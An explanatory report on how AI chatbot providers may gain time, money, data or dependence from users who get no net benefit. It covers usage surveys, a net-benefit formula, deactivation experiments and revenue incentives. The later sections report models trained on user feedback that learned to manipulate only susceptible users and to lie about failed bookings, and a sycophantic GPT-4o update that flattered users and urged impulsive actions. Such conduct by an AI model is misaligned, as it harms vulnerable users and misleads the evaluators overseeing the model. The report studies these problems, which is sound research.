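# Detecting one-sided value extraction in long-running human-AI relationships

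## What users and providers exchange in a long-running AI relationship

One-sided value extraction occurs when the company that runs an AI system (the provider) keeps gaining time, money, personal data or dependence from a user who is no better off, or is worse off, than they would be without the system. Many people now return to the same chatbot for months or years as a friend, confidant, romantic partner or regular source of advice. Some of them benefit, but for others the provider may be the only one that benefits. The two groups are hard to tell apart because users in both may come back every day and report enjoying it.

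### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer an ongoing social, romantic or supportive relationship with an AI character. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes these apps from ordinary assistants because they give empathetic rather than neutral replies, they have no particular task to finish, and their makers build them to support long-term bonds. The paper puts Character.AI at 28 million active users, Replika at 2.5 million and XiaoIce, a chatbot that began in China, at more than 660 million.

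Some people also use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for company, and most AI companionship seems to involve these assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before an experiment. Of those who had sought company or emotional support from a chatbot, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% had used purpose-built companions. How close people feel to a chatbot still depends on the type of product. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

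A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next by itself. The provider's software creates continuity by storing earlier conversations, or notes on them, and inserting the relevant parts into the text the model processes before it answers. A persona adds to this effect. The provider or the user writes down a name, a manner of speaking and perhaps a life story, and the software supplies them again each time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 19% have named their chatbot and 28% have given it instructions on how to treat them.

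Users also supply some of the continuity. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of companion products talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companions. Self-disclosure may be part of the explanation. Confiding in a chatbot, much as with a person, makes people feel closer to it, which leads them to confide more.

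### How many people use AI for company or support

Estimates for US adults range from 4% to 35%, largely because pollsters asked about different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and a quarter did so daily. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), shows that 10% of all adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

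Three months later the Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". This is higher than Pew's figures mostly because the Center used a broader definition. It counted respondents who had used a language model in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including romantic chat, company when lonely, personal advice and amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, while 20% had turned to it when lonely and 32% had used it to discuss their feelings. Those last two shares equal about 5% and 9% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's figures for companionship and emotional support.

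Verasight's poll *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 35% of adults having tried an "AI companion app" and 8% calling themselves frequent users. It is very unlikely that so many had tried Replika and its competitors, since Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly a tenth of adults or fewer used Character.AI. Many respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT.

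For long-running relationships, how often people use AI is more informative than whether they have ever tried it. In the UK sample of Kirk and colleagues, a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous twelve months, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Duration is harder to establish. In the Elon survey, 17% of companion users reported three years or more, but they were asked how long they had been "interacting with AI", not with one particular chatbot (questionnaire for *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser, 2026).

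The figures for teenagers vary in the same way. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), from a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, reported that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one a few times a month or more. The survey described companions, in words that Alabama Public Radio (2025) quotes, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and it counted ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them in that way. Narrower questions produce much lower numbers, and those numbers agree rather well:

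- In the Common Sense survey itself, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.
- Pew found 12% of US teenagers using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, as Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported.
- Among people aged 13 to 24, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, most of them with tools not meant for it, according to The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care*, from a US mental health charity.

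The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports that more than half of middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, a higher share than earlier surveys found. The wording covers how students feel when they use AI, not why they use it, so the figure may include a stressed student who wants help with homework. But use has also grown fast, and the published figures do not show how much of the difference comes from growth and how much from wording. Outside the United States, a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

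### What passes each way

Users may receive comfort, practice, entertainment or practical help. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, and a 17-year-old in Massachusetts who has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she has too many. Practice can mean rehearsing a conversation before having it with a person, and 18% of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey had used companions to practise social interaction. As for entertainment, half of the ten most popular characters on Character.AI in spring 2025 came from anime and video games.

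Users mostly rate the experience well. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% felt worse. But these users had chosen to use AI in this way, and people can feel better after a conversation without any change in their lives. The wider public is less positive, and the most common answer Gottfried and colleagues received was that chatbots neither help nor hurt people's happiness or relationships.

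The provider can gain four things. The most visible is time and attention, which companies track as engagement, measured in minutes, messages, sessions or return visits. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) used web traffic from early 2025 to compare 110 platforms. On sites that mix friendship, romance and practical support, visitors returned an average of 16 times a month and stayed about six minutes each time, or roughly an hour and a half a month. People who used general-purpose assistants for company returned nine times a month and stayed less than two minutes each time.

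Money is the most obvious of the four. Some platforms sell subscriptions that unlock explicit content and unlimited conversation, and others sell an in-app currency.

Users also give providers personal data, though less noticeably. One respondent to the Elon survey writes to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over how often to have sex, a subject the respondent never raises with friends. In the survey, 39% of companion users tell AI things they would not tell other people, and only 31% have much trust that the conversations stay private. This caution has some basis, since Qian and colleagues read the policies of 16 popular companion platforms and found that 14 claimed broad rights over what users write.

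The fourth gain is dependence, which protects the other three because a person who would find it hard to leave is more likely to accept a higher price or a worse product. Zimmermann reports in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* that 80% of US children aged 9 to 17 thought a month without AI would not be hard, but 42% of those who used it daily thought it would be. Expecting a hard month does not establish harm, since people would also struggle for a month without a car.

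### When the exchange becomes one-sided

A piano teacher also earns money, takes up hours of a pupil's week and hopes the pupil will stay, but nobody calls this extraction if the pupil learns to play. The provider's gain is therefore only half of the definition. The other half is a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the system or with a different version of it. The net benefit is what the user gains from the relationship minus what they give up for it, compared with that counterfactual.

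A lonely user has gained from a chatbot if they would have been lonelier without it, so loneliness among users does not by itself show that the chatbot harmed them. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others, but the researchers could not determine whether loneliness led them to AI, AI changed their social lives, or something else explained both the loneliness and the AI use.

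Heavy use alone is not extraction. One respondent to the Elon survey lives in isolation because of poor health and relies on AI for social contact. Several hours a day with a chatbot may be a good exchange for someone who would otherwise have no company. It would be a bad one for someone whose hours with the chatbot replaced time with friends, sleep or work, an effect that researchers call displacement. Light use does not show that the exchange is fair either, because a subscription that a user has forgotten to cancel meets the definition of extraction with hardly any use.

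Affection for an AI is not extraction either. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help in managing feelings. They argue that such reliance, like attachment or intimacy, need not damage a person's well-being or autonomy. They call it emotional overreliance only when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They treat relational harm, an adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship, as a separate concept because a person can rely too much without visible harm or suffer harm without relying too much. Extraction also involves the provider's continuing gain, which neither term covers.

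Extraction differs from a bad purchase because it continues, possibly with the user's full approval. Someone who pays for a month of a companion app, dislikes it and leaves has lost a little money and knows it. Extraction also differs from a single harmful reply, such as dangerous advice about medication, which can injure a user in one exchange without benefiting the provider. Extraction could go on for years through replies that are all kind and accurate.

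### Why it needs no intention and does not show in one conversation

Some companies use dark patterns, design choices that deceive or pressure users into acting against their own interests. But extraction can also arise in a company where nobody wants it. Kirk and colleagues describe one way training can cause it. Developers typically train models on people's approval of brief, isolated interactions, then release them for use over months. In short trials, people tend to prefer relationship-seeking models, which signal personality, feeling and personal investment to build a bond. Training on those preferences makes models more relationship-seeking.

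This preference fades over repeated conversations, however. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated relationship-seeking versions of a model 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones (on a 100-point scale) in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Developers who rely on first impressions will therefore overestimate what this warmth is worth to a long-term user.

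Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. Wanting can persist as liking fades, so users may keep returning to something they enjoy less and less. This makes the mistake more harmful than it would be if they left as the appeal faded. A product team that counts return visits would record this as success, and everyone involved could believe they were giving people what they want.

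A reader of any one conversation would probably find nothing wrong. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and a chatbot responds appropriately by comforting her. If the same thing happens every night for a year and she never calls her sister, the replies may have helped to end the relationship, even though each was appropriate on its own. Nguyen and colleagues criticize current safety testing for mostly examining individual replies, which can miss risks that build up across otherwise harmless ones.

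Longer transcripts help, but they leave out much of the information the definition requires, such as what the user pays, whether friends have drifted away and how the user would otherwise have spent the time. Monitoring at scale is also difficult when the base rate is low. If extraction affects only a small share of users, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more unaffected users than affected ones.

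## How to define and measure net benefit to the user

Net benefit is the difference between how a person fares with the chatbot and how they would have fared without it, but researchers can observe only one of those outcomes for any person. Economists faced the same problem when they studied whether social media makes its users better off, and researchers have begun to try some of their methods on chatbots.

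### The formula and a worked example

For one user over one month, the account looks like this:

Net benefit = G − T − M − D − A

- G is the value of what the user gains.
- T is the value of the time spent, with every hour counted at the rate of an ordinary hour of that person's leisure.
- M is the money paid.
- D is the expected cost of data exposure, meaning the chance that intimate conversations leak or that someone uses them against the user, multiplied by the damage this would do.
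- A is an adjustment for displaced activities: how much more the hours would have been worth than ordinary leisure.

T and A are separate so that no hour counts twice. A is positive if the chatbot replaced something better than ordinary leisure, such as dinner with a friend, and negative if it replaced something worse, such as lying awake worrying.

Ines, an invented user, moves to a new city for work and starts talking to a companion app for 20 hours a month. This example uses dollars only as a common unit. Each hour with the app gives her $8 worth of comfort and amusement, while an ordinary hour of leisure is worth $5 to her. The subscription costs $20, and the harm from data exposure is a guess of $10. Twelve of the 20 hours replace ordinary leisure. The other eight replace either evenings out with new friends, worth $15 an hour, or evenings brooding alone at home, worth $1 an hour.

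| Dollars per month | Otherwise with friends | Otherwise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (20 hours at $8) | +160 | +160 |
| Time (20 hours at $5) | −100 | −100 |
| Money | −20 | −20 |
| Data exposure | −10 | −10 |
| Displaced activities (8 hours) | −80 | +32 |
| Net benefit | −50 | +62 |

The app, the conversations, the price and the provider's gain are the same in both columns. The verdict depends on eight evening hours that no conversation log records. Nobody could fill in such a table this precisely for a real person, but it shows which unknowns matter. For example, tripling the guess for data exposure would change neither verdict.

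The pattern to look for over several months is a provider's gain that holds steady or rises while the user's net benefit is zero, negative or falling. Suppose that a year later Ines talks to the app for 30 hours a month, the price has risen to $30, and she gets only $5 worth of enjoyment from each hour. If she would otherwise spend the same share of those hours brooding, her net benefit has fallen from $62 to $8 a month, while the provider receives 50% more of both her time and her money. This is a warning sign, though she is still slightly better off than without the app. It would become extraction if her net benefit reached zero and the provider kept gaining. If she would otherwise have been with friends, her net benefit is already minus $160 a month.

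The app can also change the counterfactual. By the end of the year, her colleagues may have stopped inviting her out. If she quit tonight she would be alone, so a comparison with quitting tonight favours the app, even though the app helped cause her isolation. A comparison with never having started would include those lost friendships. The first comparison is right for deciding what would help her now, and the second for judging what the relationship has done to her.

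### How much the comparison matters in real trials

The reversal in the table also occurs in experiments. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the choice of counterfactual can change both the size and the sign of a chatbot's measured effect, and that measuring the effect on society requires comparing chatbot use with what people would otherwise have been doing.

One of Tappin's examples is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a stranger online, on YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the stranger. They rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and the small fall after YouTube could have been chance. So the chatbot was better than doing nothing and about as good as a stranger. Each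 of these four groups was small, with between 37 and 58 people, and the experiment was run in April 2023 on a chatbot that used a version of GPT-3, a much older model than today's.

A longer trial found less benefit from the chatbot. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers had 296 first-semester students text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no more for loneliness than the journal.

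These students lived among hundreds of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, noted that AI companions might be worth more to isolated people, such as some of the elderly. The researchers also chose the alternatives in both trials, so neither shows what chatbot users actually give up.

### Why continued use does not prove benefit

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, a method called revealed preference, and for most products it works well enough. By this reasoning, the app must be worth it to Ines because she knows her own life, keeps paying, and could stop at any time, so there is no need to measure net benefit separately.

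Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to do so. Across all adult users, this comes to $172 billion a year, far more than users pay. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the value per user had fallen a little since March.

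The average comes from a very uneven distribution. Half of users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Those who refused may benefit most, but they may also include the most dependent users, just as a smoker would want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. This kind of price cannot distinguish benefit from dependence, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out effects such as "digital addiction".

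The choices were also hypothetical, which is easier to fix. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised assistants, participants bid for a weekly subscription knowing that if they bid at least the cost price, they would get access at that price. This gave them a reason to bid honestly. But someone who cannot stop using an assistant would still bid high, so even an honest bid is not enough to establish net benefit.

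People can keep using a product without benefiting from it, for several reasons. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) separates two of them. Habit formation means that using a product today makes a person use it more tomorrow, which is not bad in itself because it may reflect learning. A self-control problem means that a person intends to use the product less in future but fails to when the time comes. The two do more harm together because each lapse strengthens the habit. People can also keep wanting a product after their liking for it has faded. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of this within four weeks, in conversations that brought no discernible psychosocial benefit.

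### Methods from research on social media

The most direct way to find out how users would fare without a product is to have a random group of them stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, then compared them with users who kept theirs. Those who left spent less time online and more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

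Subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people who spent a month away from Facebook. This is a small gain, about enough to move an average person from the middle of the population to the 54th percentile. These people also put a lower price on Facebook after their month away, which is a bigger problem for revealed preference because it suggests that current users may overstate what a product is worth to them. The same could be true of the prices people put on chatbots.

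Deactivation gives the effect of all use at once. It cannot separate the hours a person is glad of from the hours they regret. For that, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment had two parts:

- To measure habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended it was still 12 minutes a day below that of the control group.
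- To measure self-control problems, they gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits. Nobody had to use it, but 89% did, and their group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

People with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay for a lock on their own phone. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used the results of their experiment in a model of how people choose, and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Their academic paper on the experiment, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, which is a reason not to rely on self-reports.

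Someone can waste an hour a day on a product and still be better off for having it, so overuse alone doesn't establish net harm. American users collectively lose roughly $20 billion a year to self-control problems, according to the 2026 brief, which also cites estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

People can also stay on social media because others do. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of the offers. To quit alone, the average user wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if everyone taking part on their campus quit together, the average user would pay $24 to be included for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. The average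 value of each app was therefore positive or negative depending on whether the others kept using it. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for a product that people use because others do, but would prefer did not exist. As a check, they also asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it.

### What researchers have tried on chatbots

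*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, extends deactivation experiments to chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

The people who stayed off for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Emotional state, general well-being, and working hours did not change detectably. Some participants said they asked family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes.

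Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of these users, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result suggests that an assistant can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. In that case, A in the formula is larger than one would estimate from reading the chats. Effects on loneliness were greater among people who had held their accounts longer, but did not vary with daily minutes of use. If that holds up, daily time spent is a poor measure of what a user is losing.

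There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in. More of the one-day group dropped out before the end (26%, against 14%), though a reanalysis that corrected for this gave similar estimates. Everyone had also agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, so the study left out the people who value it most. Loneliness is also only one part of net benefit. The study did not measure the value of the help participants went without, so its results can't show whether ChatGPT was a net benefit to them.

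No chatbot version of the other two methods seems to have been published yet. The experiment with payments and limits would suit companion apps well because it separates the hours users endorse from the hours they regret. The main difficulty would be choosing how strict to make the limits. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes in a review of digital self-control tools that stricter enforcement generally cuts screen time more, and that Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss a limit easily. A user locked out of one chatbot can also open another, which is why Zhao and colleagues blocked so many.

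The product market trap probably matters less for companion apps, because a relationship with an AI character is private and people without one aren't left out of a group. It may matter more for assistants at school or work, where people could feel they have to keep up with classmates or colleagues who use them.

### Rival standards of benefit

None of these methods determines what should count as a gain. There are at least four possible definitions, and Ines could get a different answer from each.

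Momentary pleasure is the easiest to measure, by having the user rate each conversation when it ends. Ines rates most of hers eight out of ten. Well-being scales cover life more broadly. One of them, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, measures how often a person feels left out or lacks companionship, and Ines's score has not changed in a year. Considered endorsement is her judgment in a calm moment, knowing how many hours and dollars she has spent on the app. She says she would do it again. Goal fulfilment is whether she has achieved what she set out to do. In her first week she told the app that she wanted to make friends in the city, and she has made none.

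Results for real users also depend on what is measured. In the UBC trial, students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in a journal, but they were just as lonely at the end of the two weeks, as measured by the loneliness scale.

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, looked for the same gap between satisfaction and well-being in 36,027 conversation turns from 52 people who had used Replika in a 21-day trial. How much people liked the interactions did not correlate with their well-being. Liking was associated with closer ways of talking about the relationship, but also with distress and negative talk about oneself. A largely different set of distress markers was associated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness. With only 52 people, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, so it is better evidence that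 satisfaction is an unreliable proxy for well-being than that the two are unrelated.

Questionnaire scores can also differ from users' own judgement. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaires for AI dependence did not match participants' own views of whether they were dependent. This mismatch alone cannot show whether the questionnaires pick up something harmless or the participants had not noticed a problem.

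Each of the four standards has a typical failure. Pleasure ratings miss slow losses. Scales may measure things the person does not care about. People can endorse a relationship to justify the year they have already spent on it, and goals go out of date. A finding of extraction is most secure when all four standards agree. When they disagree, the finding should report the disagreement, because averaging the four would hide it.

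### Whether outsiders should judge

Many people will object to any attempt to measure whether Ines benefits from the relationship. They will say that she is an adult who values it, and that it is nobody else's business to tell her it is bad for her. People have often wrongly told others that their marriages, religions or hobbies were bad for them. Researchers can overreach too. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that chatbot addiction is real, but acknowledges critics who see too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning to justify the term, and warns against treating everyday behaviour as illness.

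The objection is strong against anyone who would impose their own idea of a worthwhile life, but much weaker if the standard comes from the user. The 31% figure for social media estimates how much of people's use goes beyond what they would have chosen for themselves in advance, so it does not depend on a researcher's opinion of Instagram. About 42% of participants in that study did not want to change how much they used their phones, and by this standard nobody needs to persuade them otherwise. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song therefore favour policies that help people act on their own long-run preferences and leave them as free as possible. The limit tool is an example, since its use was optional.

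Whether a provider keeps taking from a user who gets nothing back is a question about the provider's conduct. If the answer is yes, the provider could be required to offer limits or make leaving easier, without forbidding the user anything.

The user's own goals are an imperfect standard, however, because they can change for good reasons. Someone who signed up to practise small talk may come to value the relationship for itself. The remedy is to ask her about her goals again from time to time, and to count a new goal if she still holds it when she is away from the app.

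Net benefit is harder to measure when the chatbot has helped form the user's goals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes a pattern in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and other personal matters, without referring them back to their own values. Users often adopted its prescriptions as their own standards. If a companion app persuades Ines that she never really needed friends, she will report that she has everything she wants. Goals recorded before the relationship began, or by someone other than the provider, offer some protection.

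Some users want only company and consistently say so when asked. By their own standard, they are getting what they want, however many hours they spend. A critic who still called this extraction would need to identify a harm those users do not know about, such as one caused by how the provider uses their conversations.

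## How revenue models and training can favour extraction

Providers train new versions of a chatbot partly on conversations with users. How providers earn money influences what they train the chatbot to do, and under some revenue models they earn more by keeping users, whether or not those users benefit.

### What one more hour is worth

The pressure to prolong use depends on what a provider gains when a user stays for one more hour:

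Gain from an extra hour = P + F + V − C

- P is the money the hour brings in directly.
- F is the change in what the user is likely to pay later.
- V is the value of the data from the conversation.
- C is the cost of running the model for that hour.

| Revenue model | P, the direct income from an extra hour | What the provider has most reason to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | None | Renewals |
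| Usage-based payment | Rises with each message | More paid messages |
| In-app currency | Nothing unless the user spends | Moments when the user wants to buy |
| Advertising | Rises with each ad shown | More time and more return visits |

C matters more for chatbots than for social media because a model has to compute every reply. When P is zero, an extra hour can cost the provider more than it brings in, so the provider has a reason to ration use. For example, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it said that free-tier users could opt out of them but would get fewer free messages a day.

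A provider that charges a flat subscription can profit from longer use even though each hour adds to its expenses. Suppose Ines's app costs $20 a month and the provider spends 10 cents on every hour she uses it. The provider makes $18 a month if she talks for 20 hours and $17 if she talks for 30. If hours had no effect on renewal, it would profit most from a subscriber who never used the app. But suppose the longer hours raise her chance of renewing each month from 90% to 95%. Her average stay is one divided by her monthly chance of leaving, so it doubles from 10 months to 20, and the provider's total profit from her rises from $180 to $340.

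Usage-based payment links income most directly to hours of use, though it also lets users see what each hour costs them. It can also create a conflict of interest between an app and the company whose model it rents. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Replika once ran on OpenAI's language model. When an app pays for a model by usage, a long conversation earns money for the model's owner and costs the app money, unless the app can charge the user for it.

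Companion apps often combine several sources of income. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six popular apps and found that three carried ads and five sold premium add-ons. They argue that longer engagement raises revenue from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. This is clearest for advertising, since extra hours raise income from the other two only if they lead users to renew or buy.

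Advertising has recently become a large business for general-purpose assistants too. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads reached an annualized $1 billion within 200 days of launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer put the figure at $3 billion in early December 2026, after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. Annualized figures project recent income over a full year, so a shopping peak inflates them.

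The value of an hour of conversation to advertisers depends on its subject. Someone choosing a mattress is worth more to them than someone grieving. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company at first also kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. This left it little direct advertising income from emotional conversations. Such limits can change, however. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March.

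### From users' reactions to the chatbot's behaviour

Revenue affects what a company measures, and training can turn those measurements into behaviour. Users react to a reply by rating it, answering it, asking for another or leaving. The developer converts these reactions into labels and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labels from the text of a conversation. The developer can then generate several replies and send the one with the highest predicted score, or adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Both methods make any trait that raises the score more common, whether it is flattery, wit or accuracy.

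Companies also choose between finished versions through A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users and compare the results. If return visits count in that comparison, the company is selecting for return visits even if it never trains on them.

An early public example came from Chai Research, which runs a companion app. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. They further trained GPT-J, a language model that is small by today's standards, on novels and other literature. They also trained reward models on records of what Chai's users did after each reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it. For every message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies and the app sent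 the one the reward model scored highest.

Conversations became up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot and no reward model. In a separate 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
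| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as aiming for continuation did. This is some evidence that retention partly reflects satisfaction. GPT-J probably produced many poor replies, so some of the improvement may have come from removing them. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off, so the results are compatible with either benefit or extraction.

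Explicit ratings were a weaker guide. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could have been chance. Data from behaviour was more useful and easier to collect, since users produce it just by talking. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while a tenfold larger reward model added about five. In the formula above, this makes V positive under every revenue model, because even an hour that earns nothing provides data that helps make the next version more engaging.

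Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but Chai stayed with four because extra candidates cost more and slow the response.

### When only a few users are susceptible

Chai's reward model applied one standard to everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

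In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some would approve of a reply that encouraged them, and the background text given to the model suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of the total. It did the same in a version where the text did not describe them as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

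The obvious remedies worked only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking tool failed. Instead of lying that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip.

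Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model that targeted the 2%. To detect the targeting, an auditor would have had to examine conversations with the susceptible users, which in practice only the provider has.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation, but it cannot show how often this happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, the models were small, and training rewarded approval within one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. The experiment therefore did not produce a chatbot that builds dependence over months.

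Other research supports parts of the account. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 became steadily more relationship-seeking. Training on first impressions would produce this trend, but other causes could also explain it.

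### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). AI researchers usually call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

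The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The release process then failed to stop the update. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in A/B tests preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

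Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after launch and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. This only partly fixed the problem, because the previous version was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as sycophantic.

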